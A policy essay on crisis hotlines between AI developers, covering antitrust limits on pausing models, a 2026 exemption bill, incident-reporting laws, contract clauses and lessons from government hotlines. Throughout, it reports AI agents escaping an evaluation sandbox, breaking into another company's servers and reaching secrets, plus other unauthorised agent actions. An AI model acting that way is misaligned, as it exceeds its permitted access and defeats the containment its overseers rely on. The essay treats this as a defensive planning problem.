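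Agreeing to delay a model is much riskier. Felstead works through a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how they come to pause:

- If each developer decides for itself, without any express or implied agreement, there is little antitrust concern.
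- If developers sign a contract to pause when one of them reports a failure, a court could treat it as a restriction of output and condemn it per se.
- If each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one fails, the effect on output is similar. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
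- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

A conversation over a crisis line could start as an exchange of information and turn into an agreement. If one company says "We have stopped training, and here is what we found", the other can still decide for itself. If the other replies "we'll stop for as long as you do", the two may have made an agreement. The person who answers is safest if she writes down the facts, promises nothing, and lets her company decide separately. Even then, a plaintiff could point to the call and to two pauses on the same day as evidence of an agreement. Asking a developer to switch off an agent that has broken into one's servers should be much easier to defend, since ending a break-in takes no product off the market.

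Felstead doubts that legitimate safety collaboration would break the law. Most of it, including sharing incident reports, would probably survive the rule of reason. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue as well as the federal agencies, and private plaintiffs can ordinarily recover three times their losses under federal antitrust law. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

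### The proposed remedies and what became of them

Felstead suggests two remedies that need no legislation. One is new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, to replace those of 2000, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, or for research with at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers would have had trouble qualifying for either, so he proposes an explicit safe harbour for AI safety work, or at least an assurance that the agencies will apply the rule of reason to it. Perlman (*FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, 2026) reported in February that the two agencies were planning new guidelines. In the autumn, Mondaq's article still said that the Justice Department was reportedly considering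 updated guidance.

The other is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. No developer seemed to have asked for one when Felstead wrote, possibly because the department can decline to give its view and leave the company worse off. According to Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, the department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 and on 5 August withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A letter can therefore last long enough for most purposes, but a company can't rely on it forever, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Still, a narrowly described emergency line looks like a good candidate for one.

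Felstead's other two proposals need legislation from Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research by applying the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks the Act would cover much joint testing. But it excludes restrictions on output, so he would amend it to allow companies to agree on pauses through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also favours a new exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, based on the one Congress created for cyber threats in 2015.

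U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have since introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill similar to that last proposal. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk, as long as they acted in good faith and any other purpose was insubstantial. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Companies would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for permission.

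The bill's list of risks would suit a crisis line better than the Forum's three categories. It includes AI that substantially reduces its developer's ability to monitor, contain or switch it off, during testing as well as after release, which is a fair description of the July incident. The bill would also cover any non-federal entity, so outside evaluators and hosting companies could take part.

The protection has limits. A recipient would lose the exemption if it lacked reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. A company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose, so it would need records of why each call took place. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction by showing that the companies' conduct was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The exemption covers only antitrust law. Holland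 & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to agreements on slowing development, lists trade secrets, export controls, directors' duties and liability among the other legal risks.

The American Institute of Physics tracker entry *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. The only action it lists for either version is the introduction on 23 July.

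Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worries that the two together would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has suggested that existing law can accommodate coordination on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under the previous administration, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

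Most of this disagreement is about slowing down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, while the waiver proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would cover only certain safety conversations. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Nobody seems to object to one company telling another that it has been hacked. Developers can therefore set up a line for warnings now and leave agreements to pause out of it until the law is clearer.

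### The cybersecurity law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already covers technical warnings. It allows private companies to exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and to help each other investigate or contain a threat, without violating antitrust law. According to Inside Privacy, it also limits liability for sharing, exempts shared information from freedom-of-information requests, and lets companies keep legal privilege over what they share. The law firm Hunton also lists protections concerning how regulators may use the information.

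The hostname and the storage account that turned up in both companies' investigations in July were probably cyber threat indicators under the act. The act was in force at the time, so OpenAI and Hugging Face could have compared them on 17 July with substantial legal protection. It is much less useful for a warning that a model can help make a pathogen, which is not a cyber threat, and no use for a request to pause. The protection also covers only the sharing of information, so a developer that reports its own agent's break-in may still be liable for the break-in.

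In early December 2026 the act was due to expire on 11 December. It had lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had since renewed it only for short periods. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035. Banks, utilities and other industries have urged Congress to keep that provision (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader was still negotiating a package that might include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

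The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* raises the possibility that private information sharing would collapse without the act. Experience in 2025 suggests a milder effect, in which companies keep talking but consult their lawyers first. On a crisis line, that delay could be nearly as bad. Developers should write their agreement so that it still works if the act expires.

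### Reporting to authorities

A developer that gives a private warning must still file any report the law requires, but reporting laws do not require the warning itself. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the largest developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not require OpenAI to report the July incident because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

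The second reason is debatable. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, which isn't quite the same. OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities anyway, but a company with a similar incident and less publicity could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to tell California.

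Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The act's voluntary code of practice suggests an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. All these deadlines are too long for a crisis in which another company has hours to act, and each report goes to an authority that may not pass it on.

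The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and unenforceable in court. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These may help a company notice its own incidents, but none of them by itself obliges the company to tell a regulator or a rival.

Reporting duties can still affect a private call. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer may discover one through a victim's call. A company could also fear that what it says on the call will later appear in an enforcement action. This is why the Frontier Model Forum wants information sharing kept separate from reporting. It is mainly concerned about near misses and ambiguous early signs, which are too minor or uncertain for a formal report but useful to other developers.

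Critics worry that companies able to warn each other privately will have less reason to tell anyone else. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, has objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies under an antitrust waiver. He was talking about slowing development, but a confidential exchange among the largest companies raises the same suspicion. The Forum's account of its first year does little to ease that suspicion, because readers cannot tell whether members told each other about incidents that the public never heard about.

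Both sides have a point, and a contract can give them most of what they want. It can provide that a call neither creates nor removes a duty to report the incident. A company would then lose nothing by calling early, and a regulator would be entitled to the same reports as before. This would not help where the law requires no report, as may have been true in California in July. Only legislators can close that gap, which private warnings didn't cause.

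### The clauses of a standing agreement

Defining the agreement's scope is much of the work. The agreement should list the events it covers and explicitly include a model acting outside its authorised environment, even if the victim's systems hold no AI models. The definitions in the Senate bill are a good starting point. The agreement should be open to hosting companies and outside evaluators, who had much of the important information in the incidents of 2026. It should also list forbidden subjects, including prices, costs, customers and launch dates. A company may describe a danger and its response, but neither side should use the line to promise to delay a product.

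The agreement should first permit the receiver to use the information to contain an incident in progress, which the Forum's published terms leave unclear. The receiver should be allowed to search its logs, disable accounts, stop a run and repair its systems, but not to train a more capable model on the information or mention the caller's troubles to a customer. Someone inside each company has to enforce these limits. The Senate bill's requirement of reasonable internal controls suggests giving the details only to named responders and keeping them from staff who set prices or plan launches. If the person with authority to stop a training run also plans launches, she can be told little more than which run to stop.

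Secrecy will be the default, but it should have an end date. Companies could agree to keep details confidential until the sender publishes them or a fixed period ends, which could be extended if a flaw has not been fixed. The confidentiality clause should also state that it does not stop employees from going to the authorities. Outsiders will look for that statement after the reports of pressure on OpenAI employees in the wiki case.

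A receiver will often need to pass a warning on. In July the people at risk included users with leaked tokens and a Modal customer, none of whom would have been party to an agreement between developers. The onward-disclosure clause could let a receiver give technical indicators, without naming the source, to anyone who needs them to stop the harm. Sharing anything more would require the sender's consent. Legally required reports should not need consent. The receiver should tell the sender about such a report, ideally beforehand, but the sender should not be able to delay it.

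The parties can promise not to sue each other over a warning given in good faith that turns out to be wrong. They can also agree not to treat "we think this is ours" as an admission of fault. Without such a promise, a caller will want to be certain before calling, and by then the call may be useless. The promise should cover only the message, so that a company can still claim for damage a rival's agent does to its servers. It cannot bind users, shareholders or prosecutors, and it cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. Companies have to rely on statutes such as the 2015 act, within its limits, for protection against claims or charges from those groups.

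A company should be able to leave after giving notice, but not during an incident that involves it. Its duties of confidentiality and restricted use should continue after it leaves, and the other members should remove its contacts and access on a set date. The members also need a way to suspend a company that misuses a warning, and objective criteria for admitting new ones. Mondaq's article advises collaborating companies to consider whether their arrangement shuts out competitors. If the largest developers kept a small one off the emergency line, it would also have a complaint on safety grounds, since its models may be the next ones found on another organization's servers.

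## What hotlines between governments have shown

A written agreement can settle what a caller may say, but it can't ensure that anyone answers. Governments have run emergency lines since 1963, and their record is the best available evidence of when people answer. The record has large gaps. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points out that governments classify most crisis messages, and that nobody can rerun a crisis to see how it would have gone without the hotline. Most known cases are ones that officials chose to describe or that went wrong in public.

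### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between the American and Soviet governments typically took six hours to arrive. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger to a Western Union office. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that the staff could only pray that the messenger wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl. The White House took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. Before the White House had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

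The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It connected teleprinters, which print typed messages sent over a wire, rather than the red telephones shown in films. The designers chose text because they worried that leaders would misinterpret speech. Text also gives both sides the same record and lets the recipient consult other people before answering. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated. Because translation takes time, if a message indicated an imminent disaster, such as an accidental nuclear strike, the American crew would telephone the gist to the White House before finishing the translation.

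The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a separate radio link ran through Tangier. The second route was useful because a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. Crews tested the link every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual in even hours, and the Soviets sent Chekhov in odd ones. Even test messages could confuse people. The first one from Washington was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, and a Soviet diplomat later asked the American secretary of state what it meant. American crews learned to avoid anything that might look like a hint, such as *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose main character is a bear, a symbol of Russia.

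For eight years the two governments had a link but no agreement about when to use it. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon that could increase the risk of war. The promise to report unexplained incidents is the useful part for AI developers, because it commits a government to call before it understands what has happened. During the Carter administration, the Soviets asked Washington to stop sending routine communications over the hotline. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up separate centres for routine notices about arms control.

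Moscow and Washington first used the link in an international crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that Moscow would work for a ceasefire and hoped Washington would press Israel to accept one. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages over six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. On radar, the aircraft could have looked like the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently attacked the ship in error and that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to inform whoever needed to know. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

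Johnson's message gave Moscow an innocent explanation for something it could see for itself, and did so quickly enough to matter, though no one can know whether Soviet or Egyptian forces would otherwise have reacted. Two days later Kosygin used the same link for a threat, warning that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson responded in part by ordering American warships closer to the Syrian coast, a move the Soviets were bound to notice. A ceasefire took hold that day.

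### Calls that Beijing did not answer

According to Ruhl, the United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, who work on China at the US-based Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes several failures. Nobody answered calls on the leaders' line in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated American policy in the region, said that the few calls placed had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

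The military link did little better. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues. Karson and Koh note that it never formally suspended the telephone link, but they think the cancellations made it effectively unusable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue, because it had used force against what China called a civilian airship.

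Some of the explanations are procedural. A call on the military link first reaches a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound, and that office decides whether to forward it. Karson and Koh add that calls on the link require 48 hours' notice, which would make it useless for most emergencies even between friendly governments. Another explanation is that Beijing withdraws contact when it is displeased. American analysts have also reported a Chinese argument that crisis lines make the United States more reckless, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. An American official whose call went unanswered could not tell which explanation applied.

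The best-known success came in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise US attack before the presidential election. Ruhl writes that General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military link to reassure his counterpart, and allegedly promised to call ahead if the United States did attack. The call was planned during a period of tension, both sides had reason to want it, and two days' notice did little harm. The failures came after one country had killed, insulted or embarrassed the other. A developer would face a similar test if its agents broke into a rival's servers and it needed the rival to answer that day.

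### The working line over Syria

A military line with a narrower purpose was used more often. In September 2015, Russia began air strikes in Syria, where an American-led coalition was already bombing Islamic State. The two militaries opened a telephone line between American officers at an air base in Qatar and Russian officers in Syria. The officers used it daily to keep their aircraft apart, for instance by saying where they planned to operate. They had no authority to settle the war, but they didn't need it for their job of preventing collisions and mistaken attacks.

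On 7 April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response to a chemical attack. Shortly beforehand, it used the line to warn the Russians, who had people at the base. Russia then announced that it was suspending the flight-safety agreement behind the line. The suspension was a more credible protest than a statement of anger, because it also put Russian pilots at greater risk. It is less certain how far the officers stopped talking. When Russia announced another suspension that June, after an American jet had shot down a Syrian aircraft, the top American general said the same day that the two sides were still in contact. Apparently, a government can publicly announce that it is suspending a line while its officers keep answering it.

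Russia's announcement was at least clearer than an unanswered call to Beijing, because American commanders knew that any silence would be a protest over the strike and not the result of a broken cable.

The United States and Russia opened a similar military line after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That November an American official told Reuters that they had used it only once, and not when a Ukrainian missile landed in Poland. The Syria line probably got more use because American and Russian pilots shared the sky there, which gave the two sides something to discuss every day. Developers whose agents run on the same hosting platforms may have comparable reasons to talk, while those that share only a general worry about AI may rarely use their line.

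### The US-China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks again.

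The incident channel came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September. American officials had announced plans for it before the two leaders met. As the summit ended on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still said the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House published its account a few hours later, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both official texts. The American text announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The Chinese text instead refers to "AI incidents", and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, refers to "AI-related incidents".

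In much writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, which would make an "SI incident" a rare and extreme event. The American government, however, uses the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order making this change, which Trump, who prefers the new term, signed on 29 September. The two texts therefore probably cover the same systems. But the governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on the name. The White House said that both sides would use "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

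The bigger problem is that neither sentence defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Washington and Moscow had a similar gap between 1963 and 1971, but everyone could recognise a nuclear explosion, whereas it is much easier to treat a model taking over a package server as someone else's responsibility.

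Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave a fuller account in remarks that the Treasury released on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He said the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models and was meant to reduce misunderstandings. The governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing models before release. He gave no starting date and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert, so nearly seven weeks after the announcement the channel was still under development.

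Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian news magazine Veja, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of the technology. These positions are compatible with a hotline, since a hotline would not regulate AI. The magazine expected the two sides to settle the channel's details within days. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough.

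Back in Washington the next day, Bessent described a different result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The report does not mention the incident channel. None of these accounts gives an opening date, a host agency or a list of events that would justify a call. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

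### Why a warning may have to go through two governments

An American developer that finds a Chinese company's agent in its systems has few people to call. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, and personal contacts between the two countries have become risky. In November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and the same news reports covered spying allegations around the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia. An engineer who privately sent technical details to a Chinese laboratory that week would have faced questions about it.

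The law also limits what companies can tell each other directly. American companies have to consider export controls before sending technical information to China. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid passing details of an undisclosed software vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that found a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory could tell JFrog but would have difficulty warning OpenAI, which only used the product. Going through a government at least gives both companies official backing.

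It also adds people to the chain. Under one arrangement that Karson and Koh suggest, an American warning might go from the developer to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the laboratories, and then to the State Department. It would then go to China's foreign ministry, to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models, and finally to the Chinese company. The warning would be handed over five times, compared with once in a direct call. If each of the four offices in between took only two hours to find the right person and decide what to do, the warning would arrive after eight hours. In July, OpenAI's agents took less time than that to access hundreds of the company's own secrets.

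Each office may also change the message. A diplomat might summarise "this hostname appears in our logs at 04:38" as "suspicious activity originating in your country", which the receiving company can't search for. Officials might remove details to protect a source or a company's secrets. A message also means something different when it comes from a government instead of an engineer. "Your company's agent is in our network" is a request for help when a hosting firm sends it, but close to an accusation when the State Department does. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments which already distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

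Attaching the original technical indicators unchanged would solve part of this. The summary could then be as diplomatic as necessary, as long as the hostname, times and account names reached somebody who could check them.

Governments also can't pass on what companies don't tell them. OpenAI did not know between 11 and 19 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it could not have told any official. Even when a company knows, the law may not require it to report, as California's apparently did not in July. If a Chinese official had asked Washington that week whether an American model was loose, Washington might have said no, honestly but wrongly.

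Karson and Koh accept that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, and that one government's poor information could confuse the other. They still think the governments should start now, because the risks are growing quickly and a channel takes time to set up. This seems right, since an unused channel costs little and companies have more reason to report incidents if someone who can help will hear about them. But until reporting improves, governments will mostly use the channel for incidents that are already too big to hide.

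### What researchers recommend

Karson and Koh published the most detailed proposal a few months before the September agreement, and describe it as provisional. They want a voluntary channel, between the two countries only, that would carry technical facts and impose no commitments. It would cover shared dangers such as theft by criminals, malfunctions and loss of control. Other channels would handle attacks that a state had clearly carried out. Civilian agencies would be in charge, because military contacts are usually among the first things governments cut off in a quarrel. Officials would also exchange non-emergency messages regularly to keep the channel working.

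That last suggestion is compatible with the Soviet complaint about routine traffic, as the hourly tests show. Test messages confirm that the link works and keep the crews in practice, but using the link for ordinary business teaches people to stop treating its messages as urgent.

Other proposals differ mainly in scope. Ruhl would cover military as well as civilian systems, either through a new line or through an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. He takes the 1971 agreement as his model, and suggests that the two countries could also notify each other of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. His example of a military drone that malfunctions in the South China Sea is a good argument for including the armed forces, but the empty room that Campbell described suggests that communication shouldn't depend on them.

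In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren give priority to regular meetings. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments see some value in attending. Meetings would also let the people at each end of a hotline get to know one another, but they can't replace a hotline staffed day and night.

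The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes that the wider dialogue could produce a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase. The September agreement falls between these views, because the governments have promised a channel but, as far as the published texts show, no red lines.

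Two features of Karson and Koh's proposal would make it less useful to developers. First, it defines an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious for the companies involved, but it probably would not have qualified. Second, the proposal excludes attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. This is sensible between governments that distrust each other, but asking "is this yours?" could have saved Hugging Face and OpenAI several days in July, and that question would be hard to ask over a channel that avoids attribution. If an American and a Chinese company ever face the same situation, their governments may need to let engineers compare hostnames without anyone admitting fault.

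### Where companies differ from governments

The hotline between Washington and Moscow connected only two governments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would need 15 lines to connect every pair, and ten organisations would need 45. A shared exchange would be simpler, but more people would hear each message and the caller would have less control over it. People outside the arrangement may also need a warning. In 1967 Johnson could rely on Kosygin to tell Nasser, but nobody had a comparable duty to tell the Modal customer whose application the agents had taken over.

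Companies also compete for customers. The two superpowers were rivals, but each had an overwhelming interest in avoiding nuclear war, which gave them reason to send reassuring messages and to believe them. A developer can survive a rival's crisis and may gain business from it. If a warning persuades a competitor to take a product offline for a day, the sender benefits whether or not the warning is true. Governments lie to each other too, but a hotline message about a nuclear accident offered less prospect of immediate profit.

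Johnson couldn't be sued over what he told Kosygin, but a company could be sued over its message, so its lawyers will want to read it first. Officials must also approve every word of a government's message, and the Zhongnanhai office that decides whether to forward a call is an extreme case. But the presidents and premiers who used the Moscow link could overrule their officials, while an engineer on the night shift can't overrule her company's general counsel.

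Most government hotlines carry explanations from people who know what their own forces are doing. Johnson knew that the aircraft near the *Liberty* were American and why he had sent them, and American officers in Qatar knew where their own pilots were. The difference that mattered most in July was that OpenAI didn't know where its agents were or that it was responsible. A call between developers will often have to begin with someone who has found a strange hostname asking about it, and the person who answers may sincerely believe that it has nothing to do with her.

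## Setting up and using a line between developers

Setting up a line begins with choosing people who are allowed to search their company's records and to stop an expensive operation. Someone who gets a call about a strange hostname has to search those records to find out whether it concerns her company, and she may then have to stop an operation. The procedure below adapts ordinary security practice and recent American guidance. This kind of line probably doesn't exist yet, so the time limits are untested starting points.

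### Choosing who answers

Each company needs a duty officer at all hours, and a deputy in case the officer is ill or on another call. If both can sleep with a phone beside the bed, six trained people are enough, each serving one week in six as officer and another as deputy. Staffing both posts around the clock with people who are awake would take 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff. A company that already has security staff working nights can train some of them instead.

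The duty officer should have written authority to pause a training or test run, cancel credentials, disconnect a machine, and give the other company whatever technical details the agreement permits, all without asking anyone. She needs no say over products or policy, just as the officers on the Syria line had none over the war. She should not be in charge of the run she may have to stop. Her company should also promise not to punish her for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or she will look for someone senior to approve it before she acts.

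Participants in a government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It recommends deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and automating the response. Automation can stop a company's own agent within seconds, but people still have to persuade the other company to act.

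Many victims will not be on anyone's contact list. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, including the Australian government's Medicare portal. He has security services to sell, but he is right that such an agency would not belong to a group of AI developers. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to create channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. A developer should publish a phone number for these reports and connect it to the same duty officer.

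### Separate lines or a hub

Connecting every pair among ten companies takes 45 lines (in general, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* companies), while connecting each company to a shared hub takes ten links. An eleventh company would add ten lines to the first network and one link to the second. Testing every connection monthly would take 540 tests a year with separate lines and 120 with a hub.

A hub's drawback is that every member depends on it. If it is offline 1% of the time, members cannot use it to reach each other for more than three and a half days a year. A hub with access to the messages' contents would also hold a record of its members' worst incidents. An intruder could read the members' warnings about him, or send false ones in a member's name if the companies relied on the hub to identify callers.

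| Layout for ten companies | Connections to maintain | Who can read a message | If part of it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate line for every pair | 45 | The two companies | One pair loses contact |
| A hub that relays messages | 10 | The two companies, and the hub unless they encrypt the message | All 45 pairs lose contact if the hub goes down |
| A hub that keeps the directory, with direct calls | 10 | The two companies | Members can still call, but cannot update their contacts |

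For most purposes, the best arrangement seems to be a hub that maintains one list of names, numbers and keys, while companies with a problem call each other directly. Each member prints a copy of the list. The hub can also relay warnings that everyone needs, such as a flaw in shared software, and reports from companies that want to stay anonymous.

On 4 August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which could fill this role. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the draft principles include confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, and timely notice to affected organisations. No single vendor would control the findings. Members would analyse failures together, and the exchange could publish tests and detection rules for anyone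 to use.

SAFE would reach far beyond the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, but its published principles are mostly about learning from incidents. They set no deadline for "timely" notice and don't mention on-call staff. As proposed, SAFE could keep the directory and collect reports of near misses, but a company whose agent was out of control on another company's servers would still need to call that company directly.

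Near misses may be the most useful thing to collect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar systems need to know about it. The co-founders of AIUC, which works on insurance and standards for AI agents, suggest in SC Media that companies be allowed to report anonymously. They cite NASA's system for collecting confidential reports of aviation incidents. In a crisis, however, the receiver of an anonymous report can't ask the sender to check another log unless the hub passes questions back.

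### A second route

A backup route is useful only if it doesn't fail together with the main one. The companies should ask whether each system the backup needs would still work if an intruder had administrator control of their networks, and whether the intruder could read the messages. Company email, chat and internet telephones often fail both tests because they share one login system. If one of the OpenAI secrets that agents reached in July had given them access to the responders' chat, the agents could have read the plan for stopping them.

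A reasonable backup is for each company to keep two mobile phones that are on different networks and outside the control of its login system. The duty officer and deputy carry them, along with a printed contact card. The two companies should compare their arrangements, since both may have chosen a messaging service that runs on the same cloud provider.

Most planning for backup communications deals with outages. CISA, for example, has joined the FBI and foreign partners in issuing guidance on the subject, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. Outages are easier to handle because everyone notices them, whereas a compromised chat system keeps working normally while an intruder reads the messages. Either officer should therefore be able to demand a switch to the backup on suspicion alone, without explaining why over the suspect line.

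### Proving who is calling

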